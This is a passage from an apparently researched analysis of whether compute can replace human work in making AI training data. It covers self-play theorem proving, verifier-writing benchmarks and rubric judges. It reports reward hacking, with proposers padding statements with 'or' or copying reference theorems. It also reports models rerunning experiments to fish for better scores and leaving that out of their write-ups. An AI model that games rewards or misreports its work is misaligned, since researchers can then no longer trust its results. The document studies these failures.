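The estimate of compute costs may also be too high. Erdil and colleagues use the price customers pay for tokens, because a laboratory could sell the compute instead of training with it. That price is a fair measure only if customers would buy all of the compute at that rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro*, a post on whether better environments will speed up AI progress, guessed that a long rollout costs between 10 cents and \$1, compared with \$7.50 in Mechanize's calculation. With 100 to 1,000 rollouts, training on a hard task would cost between \$10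 and \$1,000. A commenter on the post thought Mechanize had overstated likely spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more, but agreed with the general direction.

Even if the sum is right, the money for better tasks doesn't have to go to people. At \$15 per million tokens, \$2,000 buys 133 million tokens, which a model could use to write a task, attempt it, look for loopholes and revise it. Agent World Model spent about 6 cents per task.

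### How easily one input replaces the other

Two inputs can be complements or substitutes to varying degrees, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer would change the ratio of the two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%. When $\sigma$ is low, one input is a poor replacement for the other.

Let $c$ be the compute and $h$ the human work that go into a body of training data, each measured as a multiple of its starting amount. A simple formula with constant elasticity and equal weights is

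$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}c^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the data, which starts at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes $Q = 2/(1/c + 1/h)$. If human work stays at 1 and compute rises tenfold, quality rises to $2/1.1$, or about 1.8. More compute can only shrink the $1/c$ term towards zero, so quality never passes 2. At an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold increase gives $\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$, or about 4.3, and there is no ceiling.

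| Compute, with human work unchanged | Quality at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At the low elasticity, Sufficiency is true only in a technical sense. Quality keeps rising with compute, but increasing compute from 100 to 1,000 times its original level raises quality by less than 1%.

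The formula also shows how much compute a developer would need in order to cut human work without losing quality.

| Human work removed | Compute needed at elasticity 0.5 | Compute needed at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 times | 1.11 times |
| 40% | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | No amount is enough | 1.7 times |
| All of it | No amount is enough | 4 times |

The first row shows why the experiments so far leave so much room for disagreement. When a developer replaces only a tenth of the human work, the two elasticities predict almost the same result, so compute appears able to replace human work under either one. The predictions differ clearly only when compute has to replace a large part of what people do. Self-Play SWE-RL, for example, still relied on repositories that programmers had written, so its success is compatible with a low elasticity overall.

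Spending data covering several years could provide better evidence. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to human work, and laboratories choose the cheapest way to reach a given quality. The ratio of spending on people to spending on compute would then roughly triple if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, stay the same if it were 1, and fall to a tenth if it were 2. So if the share spent on human work grew as compute got cheaper, that would suggest the two are complements.

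The formula is a simplification, because real inputs won't have one fixed elasticity. Compute probably replaces people more easily in mathematics, where a proof checker can judge the result, than in slide design. Compute also becomes a better substitute as models get better at writing and checking tasks, so an elasticity measured in 2025 might not be a good guide to 2027.

### What laboratories have paid

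The best public figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews and from Kourabi and Patel's market reporting, both from early 2026.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About \$20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
| Contract with one environment company | \$300,000 to \$500,000, or often \$1 million or more per quarter |
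| Exclusive rights to environments and tasks | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. At \$20,000 each, every hundred would have cost \$2 million, and OpenAI could reuse the copies for later models. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. They believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, because programmers' unpublished work is a good source of tasks. A developer with plenty of compute still has to get that code from someone else.

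Total spending is less certain. According to Barber and Denain, the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year, though it may not have spent that much. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, had annual revenue of close to \$1 billion. Its older competitor Scale AI took in more than \$1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of the company. Both companies' revenues include sales of many kinds of human data besides tasks for agents.

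Laboratories spend far more on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about \$19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

These purchases are good evidence that experts and environments were worth their price to the laboratories that bought them. Competing laboratories would hardly have paid hundreds of dollars per task if models could already produce equally good tasks for a few cents. But these prices reflect what was available at the time. They don't show that the work can't be automated, and they give laboratories a strong reason to try. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that are training models to write grading rubrics, the lists of criteria a judge uses to score an answer. People still wrote most rubrics at the time, but the two analysts saw considerable promise in automating them.

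Human work could be important even if developers spend little on it. If compute costs \$19 billion and human-made data \$1 billion, the data might still determine how much the compute achieves. To find out, a developer would have to compare the gain from spending another million dollars on each, and those comparisons are private.

### How much of the experts' work models can take over

Experts who write training tasks have to find things that the current model gets wrong but could learn, which gets harder as models improve. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has run into the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. On GDPval, which experts judge, GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten human professionals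 in about 71% of comparisons by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel.

If experts need more time to write a task that the model can't do, each useful task costs more, and developers have more reason to use models to write tasks instead. A model that does a job as well as an expert may also be able to write good tasks for it. But doing a job and judging it are separate skills, and GDPval still relied on experts to judge which work was better.

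#### Models in the research laboratory

Designing training data is part of AI research, so the share of research that models do is relevant evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

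A jump from 1% to 26% in six months makes it hard to believe that research judgement will stay out of AI's reach for long. But there is reason for caution, because Anthropic's own models did the rating, and "led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. People therefore still decide what is worth doing and whether the result is acceptable, and supporters of the opposing view say compute can't supply either of those judgements.

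Greenblatt's argument suggests that even if good environments are a separate input, they may not be a decisive one. In 2025 Greenblatt expected continued improvements in environments to account for a good part of future progress. But laboratories had been improving their environments all along, and the existing rate of progress already reflected that. Without new advances of this kind, progress would have slowed. So Greenblatt did not expect a sudden jump from buying better environments or from models learning to build their own. AI would help people build environments long before it could do so mostly alone, so the benefit would arrive gradually.

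AI progress has since sped up more than Greenblatt expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

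This weakens the claim that progress will stay on trend, but it doesn't show that better environments caused the change. AI assistance ranges from writing code to running experiments, and Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where the case for separate human inputs was already weakest.

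#### A test of research judgement

Epoch AI directly tested the harder part, whether models can invent a training method, in an experiment reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper describing the technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a good existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

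GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, which was a lot. Even this gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, came closer but didn't match the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing it.

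How the models reported their results is at least as relevant to the question of verifiers. When they stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers had to examine every result to find out which ones were real.

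This was a single invention, and discovering a training method is harder than writing another software task, so the result is weak evidence about routine task-writing. It is better evidence about the hardest work, such as inventing a new kind of environment or deciding what a high score should mean. Prime Intellect, which runs a marketplace for environments, saw a similar pattern in its autonomous research runs. Some models chose and carried out experiments much better than others, but none invented a fundamentally new method.

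Results are more mixed for ordinary professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and held them to the same standards as people. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers set. This time the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard for employees in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Epoch needed staff who could recognise good work to measure this progress. A laboratory training models on such tasks would need the same judgements, or a model that had learned to make them reliably.

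## Whether self-play keeps improving as compute grows

If the quality of training data comes down to compute, longer self-play runs should keep producing better models. Those who disagree expect gains to level off once a run has used up what people put into it. Most published runs are too short to settle the question, because both sides expect gains at the start. The comparison of methods in *Socratic-SWE*, for example, covered three rounds.

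Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer. They note that in principle the proposer and solver could keep improving together without limit, yet existing systems stop improving. They attribute this to the usual practice of rewarding the proposer for tasks that are hard for the solver. Over a long run, the proposer learns to write tasks that are hard only because they are convoluted, and the solver learns little from them.

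### Two hundred rounds on 3,323 theorems

Bailey and colleagues worked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a proof checker can verify. They tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 statements, which ranged from school to undergraduate level. Software had translated the statements from ordinary mathematics problems, and filters had removed many that were easy or seemed to be false.

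Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters that already had extensive training in Lean. One copy is the solver and another the proposer. The third is a guide, which judges the proposer's work. Each round goes like this:

1. The solver attempts every target theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
2. For each theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related statement that might help with it.
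3. The solver attempts each new statement eight times.
4. The guide scores each new statement for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it is written.
5. Training updates the solver on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solves more than half the time, and updates the proposer on its rewards. The guide stays the same.

The proposer's reward is the product of two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

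The score $R_{\text{solve}}$ is the same as Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of statements in the round. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, adds up to 2 points for a simple conclusion and adds 1 if every premise is necessary. A very complex conclusion reduces the guide's score to zero. A lemma with a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises gets $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$ from the guide. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75 and the product of the two scores is $0.75 \times 7 = 5.25$, which the system then rescales against the rest of the round.

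The main run produced over 6 billion tokens. To estimate where it was heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of target theorems that the solver had proved at least once:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$, the number of answers the model has generated, stands in for compute. $R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the value of $C$ at which the run has covered half the distance from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ were 1, a run of ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ answers would cover 91% of that distance, and a run of a hundred times $C_{\text{mid}}$ would cover 99%.

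Self-play's fitted ceiling was about 7% higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained on the same theorems without a proposer. Self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per theorem.

But by then the small model had attempted each theorem about 1,600 times and had trained on its successes. The comparison shows that practice can make up for size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the small model had become the better prover in general. Self-play also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. This comparison also favours self-play, because Bailey and colleagues counted only theorems the other method had failed to prove and let self-play generate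 twice as many answers. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have proved some of them too.

### Removing the targets, the guide or the proposer's training

Bailey and colleagues then repeated the experiment with parts of the system missing.

| Version | Theorems proved | Statements from the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% | Similar in length and form to the targets |
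| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% | Long, with many alternatives joined by "or" |
| Frozen proposer, no guide | Fewer, but more than without self-play | Soon too easy for the solver |
| No targets, no guide | No more than without self-play | Often hard, but no help with the targets |

The targets made the biggest difference. The version without targets also lacked the guide, but self-play kept most of its benefit when only the guide was removed. Without targets to aim at, the proposer still wrote plenty of statements of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help prove more of the target problems. *GASP* takes a similar approach in programming, using hard real problems to steer the proposer.

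Without the guide, the share of statements with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Adding alternatives is an easy way to make a statement harder without making it more useful. A proof of A also proves "A or B or C", but the solver first has to work out which of the three is provable. The solver got more problems that it could sometimes solve in this version, but it proved fewer targets. A task with a suitable pass rate is therefore not necessarily worth training on.

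A frozen proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, but it also can't keep up with the solver. As it improved, the solver had fewer and fewer generated problems to train on, until the method amounted to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver can also stall self-play. Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's answers soon became nearly identical across attempts, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer therefore got almost no reward to learn from, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

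### How far the result supports Sufficiency

The fitted curve can't show that self-play would keep improving forever, because its formula assumes a ceiling. Some ceiling is unavoidable, since no system can prove more than 100% of a fixed set, so what matters is how high it is. A ceiling of 67.1% would leave about 1,100 theorems unproved. Some of these may be false statements that the filters missed, and no amount of compute could prove those.

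The estimate is also uncertain. When Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The guide's advantage of 1.6 percentage points is only slightly larger. Stronger evidence for the guide is that the version with it was ahead throughout training, while the version without it visibly drifted into convoluted statements. Leaving out the last 30% of the main run lowered the estimated ceiling by 1.6%, so a forecast made at that point would have been slightly too low.

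Because a theorem counts as proved after a single success, the main score can't fall even if the solver gets worse. But the share of targets that the solver could prove within eight attempts also rose steadily, so the solver was not getting worse. It is less clear whether the skill carries over to other work, because Bailey and colleagues measured progress on the same theorems they used to steer the proposer.

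People also assembled the target set. Before the main experiment, they did a long test run, checked the generated problems for flaws, and rewrote the guide's prompt so that it would mark flawed problems down. They would have to repeat this work if the proposer found another way to earn rewards for useless problems. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which generated problems soon led to a proof of the target. That would replace some of the human work with compute, but they haven't tried it.

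More compute kept producing useful data for 200 rounds while human input stayed fixed. This supports Sufficiency in a field where a proof checker gives a reliable score and people have already chosen the problems worth solving.

### The learnable-information diagnosis

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give a more general explanation of why self-play stalls. They argue that a loop can keep producing data without producing anything more for the model to learn. They measure what is left to learn with epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited time can find in data. They propose three remedies:

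- Pass the solver's improvements back to the proposer and verifier. Writing and checking a task is often easier than solving it, so a model can train a solver that is better than itself. But the solver will outgrow the tasks if the other roles don't catch up.
- Increase the model's capacity as the run goes on, by adding parameters or allowing longer reasoning, so that it can learn more complicated patterns.
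- Have the model look for outside material that suits its current weaknesses, and keep finding new kinds of task to make from it.

A developer could implement the first two remedies with compute. Only the third requires something from outside the self-play loop, so the diagnosis is more compatible with Sufficiency than it might seem. But Liu and colleagues reject the idea that scale alone is enough, arguing that a larger model practising the same kinds of task may mostly memorize them.

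Liu and colleagues first measured how much solvers of different sizes could learn from code puzzles like those in Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote puzzles with more to learn. As the solvers got larger, the amount they measured rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to large models memorizing the puzzles. In the second experiment, they ran Absolute Zero's self-play for nine iterations with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows every other iteration for two of the three puzzle types, with epiplexity in thousands of bits.

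| Iteration | Induction: solver's reward | Induction: epiplexity | Abduction: solver's reward | Abduction: epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.296 | 75.7 | 0.147 | 48.8 |
| 3 | −0.273 | 458.9 | 0.733 | 49.2 |
| 5 | −0.157 | 76.5 | 0.847 | 50.2 |
| 7 | −0.188 | 462.1 | 0.878 | 181.3 |
| 9 | −0.150 | 474.3 | 0.941 | 49.2 |

The solver's rewards mostly rose while epiplexity jumped up and down. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewards can keep rising even after the self-play loop has stopped producing anything new to learn.

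The jumps may come from how the value is measured, though. In all nine iterations, the value for induction was either about 76 or between 459 and 474. The method trains a model on the puzzles for several passes and takes the value from whichever pass gives the best overall fit. If the best pass changed from one iteration to the next, the value could jump even though the puzzles had hardly changed. The experiment also didn't test any of the three remedies, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated. Their diagnosis is plausible, but this experiment gives it little support.

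### Runs that rise and then decline

Better evidence of a plateau came in September 2026. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds each on a model with 4 billion parameters. With every method, the model improved, levelled off and then got worse. In the basic run, which they built on R-Zero, the model's output also became less varied. The table gives that run's results on 500 mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on.

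| Round | Success rate per attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Different correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Wang and colleagues also looked for an early warning. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how badly it predicted the next round's text. If $\ell_{t-1}(D)$ is the small model's average prediction error per token on data $D$, the information gain of round $t$ is

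$$\ell_{t-1}(D_t) - \ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1}) = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

The equality holds if the small model fits the previous round exactly. The KL term measures how far the new round's distribution $P_t$ has moved from the previous round's. The other two terms give the change in entropy, or unpredictability. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

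Stopping each run once the gain stayed that low for two rounds raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. This prevented damage but didn't make further compute useful. In another experiment, adding selected problems from public mathematics collections raised the average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7. The measure also detects novelty more than learnability, since a round of random text would score highly for being hard to predict.

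Wang and colleagues use the data processing inequality to prove that a closed loop can't gain information about the skill being trained. The proof assumes that no signal comes from outside the model, and a sound verifier provides one. Absolute Zero got its answers from Python, so the proof can't explain its decline.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found a similar rise and fall without a proposer. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of competitive-programming tasks with an automatic grader. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but the pattern also appeared in series of shorter runs at two model sizes. Because the task set was fixed, a failing proposer can't have caused the fall. Lin attributes the pattern to training that first strengthened useful habits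 and then narrowed the model around whatever earned rewards.

Switching from a basic form of reinforcement learning to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score at the end of ten short, consecutive runs from 11.8% to 20.7%. Using the basic form but stopping soon after its expected peak gave 22.2%. But even with GRPO, the model's score fell by about 17 points between the peak and the end of each short run.

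A decline is therefore weak evidence that compute can't make good data, because the way the solver is trained can also cause a decline. Bailey and colleagues' result with CISPO supports this. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) points to another cause, the gate that controls which generated tasks enter training.

### A better reward on the same theorems

*CompassPlay* (2026) returns to the same 3,323 theorems with a different reward for the proposer. Two tasks can be equally hard for the solver but differ in how much they teach it, so this reward measures whether practising a new task should help with a reference task:

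$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The gradient $g$ describes how training on a correct solution to the new task would change the solver's parameters, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ does the same for the reference task. The reward is 1 if both tasks would change the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Calculating this reward takes much less compute than training a copy of the solver on each batch of new tasks to see what it learns.

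In the Lean experiment, the proposer's prompt included a reference theorem that the solver had already proved. The proposer soon learned to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the statements eligible for a reward were near copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought the share of near copies below 0.5%. As with Bailey and colleagues' guide, people had to notice a failure and design a way to prevent it.

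With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as a method with a reward based on pass rates did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 theorems and the other method 2,010. Each method was run only once, so this small difference is little evidence that CompassPlay could ultimately prove more.

In programming, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. Over the last quarter of training, CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. But each CompassPlay step takes more compute. After about 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, CompassPlay led by only about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

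### Reasons to expect further growth

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which self-play would not level off. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover would have nearly the same success rate on both. The proposer moves from known theorems to their neighbours. Suppose that every finite set of theorems $A$ has enough links leading out of it:

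$$\kappa\,|\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

Here $|\partial A|$ is the number of links that leave the set, $\deg(A)$ is the total number of links at its members, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Under further assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

But that number can grow without the prover learning much, because adding "or B" to a known theorem, with a different B each time, produces unlimited provable statements. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems that lie within a few links of the known ones. This count is higher when knowledge is spread over many areas. It is not known whether real mathematics meets their conditions.

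*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev et al., 2026) provides experimental evidence of continued growth. Its two models start from random parameters rather than from a model trained on human text. A generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and a learner practises predicting their output. The generator gets a higher reward for programs that continue what the learner has recently been learning. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding difficulty, but the generator could have got that reward just by adding random bytes.

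They then tested the learner on text, images, music and other natural data that neither model had trained on. Across several model sizes, the prediction error fell with compute $C$ along the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, $A$ sets the scale and $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement. The rates were similar to those from training directly on natural data. Error fell much more slowly with added compute when the programs came from a fixed random source than when the generator adapted to the learner.

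This is good evidence that useful general patterns can come from compute with very little human material. People chose some of the training settings by testing on natural text and DNA, but they didn't train the models on either. Even when the rates are similar, the results can differ because the remaining error $E$ can still be much higher. Predicting bytes is also very different from completing tasks in software.

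Self-play runs for software agents are still too short to tell whether improvement continues as compute grows. When Liang and colleagues tried Self-Play SWE-RL on a 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 28.2%, 28.6% and 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro after successive rounds. Each score varied by more than a point between repeated evaluations, so these results don't show whether the model was improving slowly or had plateaued.

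### What would settle the question

A better test would run self-play on software repair for hundreds of rounds, with at least three model sizes and several random seeds. Every run would use the same repositories, prompts and verifiers. The developers would test the models on problems that hadn't influenced the proposer, and compare the results with ordinary reinforcement learning given the same total compute. They would also record every hour people spent reading generated tasks, fixing loopholes or changing rewards.

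If scores kept rising at every size without such intervention, Sufficiency would have strong support outside mathematics. If each model levelled off but larger ones reached higher scores, more compute would still help, but developers would have to use it for larger models instead of longer runs. If all sizes levelled off at about the same score and improved only after people intervened, further gains would keep requiring human work, and the records would show how many hours each one took.

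## Whether models can check their own training tasks

Generating more tasks helps only if the bad ones stay out of training and good work on the rest earns a good score. The two sides' second disagreement is over whether models can do this checking themselves. If they can, more compute can improve the quality of the data as well as increase the quantity. Otherwise, people have to keep doing the checking, and buyers of environments already name reward hacking as their main concern.

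### A gate that runs every program twice

*Survive or Collapse*, published in May 2026, compares two ways of keeping self-play sound: filtering the tasks with a gate and improving the rewards. The experiments follow the design of Absolute Zero, with a 4-billion-parameter model and only the tasks in which the solver predicts a program's output. The runs combined different versions of three settings:

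- With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in the right format got in.
- A grounded solver earned its reward by matching Python's output. The alternative was a reward for agreement, which ignored Python. If 12 of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those 12 earned 12/16.
- The proposer earned more when the solver did badly. A grounded proposer's reward used Python's output as the correct answer, while an ungrounded proposer's reward used whatever output the proposer had claimed.

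| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy in a simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
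| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, every version learned, even the one in which neither reward used Python's output. That version still used Python, because the gate executed each program. A program that passes the gate has one definite output, which probably makes the majority answer across attempts more likely to be right.

With the gate off, accuracy on Python fell almost to zero regardless of how solvers were rewarded. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer in every attempt, and within about 200 steps they were earning nearly the maximum reward for answers that were nearly all wrong. Once all 16 attempts match, each earns the full reward, right or wrong, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

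Grounded solvers failed instead because their training pool filled with programs whose output can change from run to run, for example when it depends on the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Matching one of those outputs is partly luck, so the solvers learned little from the reward.

The simpler language in the last column separates these causes. It has 15 operators, such as addition and "if", and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, so ambiguous programs can't occur. Without the gate, grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy in this language, while solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. Ambiguous programs therefore explain why the grounded solvers failed, and the agreement reward explains why the solvers trained on it did.

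With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run unexpectedly collapsed sooner when the proposer had access to the true outputs. The proposed explanation is that a proposer grounded in this way writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts converge on the same answer faster. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the gate. Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the simpler language the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

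The researchers also tested a leaky gate, which let in a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. A 5% leak barely changed test accuracy, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak, so a developer who watched only test scores would have had little warning.

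The check that made the difference required only two runs of a short program. It took so little compute because Python already existed and could be used to test whether a program had a definite output. Python couldn't be used to test whether a program was worth learning from, which is why the self-play runs in Lean also needed a guide. A developer who wants to train an agent to write legal advice has no comparable way to check its tasks by running them.

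### When a model has to write the check

Many agent tasks fall between these cases. In the bicycle-rental service, software can compare the database before and after an attempt, but someone has to specify which changes count as success. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 solutions the models hadn't seen, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

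The verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, and its verifiers accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of the rejections of valid solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. A model trained with such a verifier learns nothing false from it, but the task is wasted.

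In one banking task, the agent had to file a credit card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup. The model had tried to test its verifier, but its sample solution left out the same lookup, and it never confirmed that any complete solution passed.

More reasoning didn't fix this. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high changed its score by +0.5 points with one agent program and −1.3 with another, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the model could execute code only 20 times in each environment, and at high effort it used all 20 on most of the tasks that needed them. This weakens the result as evidence against compute, because the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model could also test more.

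Better instructions helped more. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, gave a model a list of the evidence its verifier would see, nine principles for writing checks and a library of rules from the field. On τ²-bench, the model's verifiers reached an agreement of 0.79 with the official ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.25 without the principles and to 0.47 without the library. The library's airline and banking rules came from the benchmark's own materials, and the model could apply them when given them but couldn't reliably guess them.

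### Rubrics and judging models

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often use a rubric and have a judging model decide whether a response meets each of its weighted criteria. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for plain language. A response that does everything except ask the age earns 7/10.

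*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judging models make mistakes. It compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
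|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
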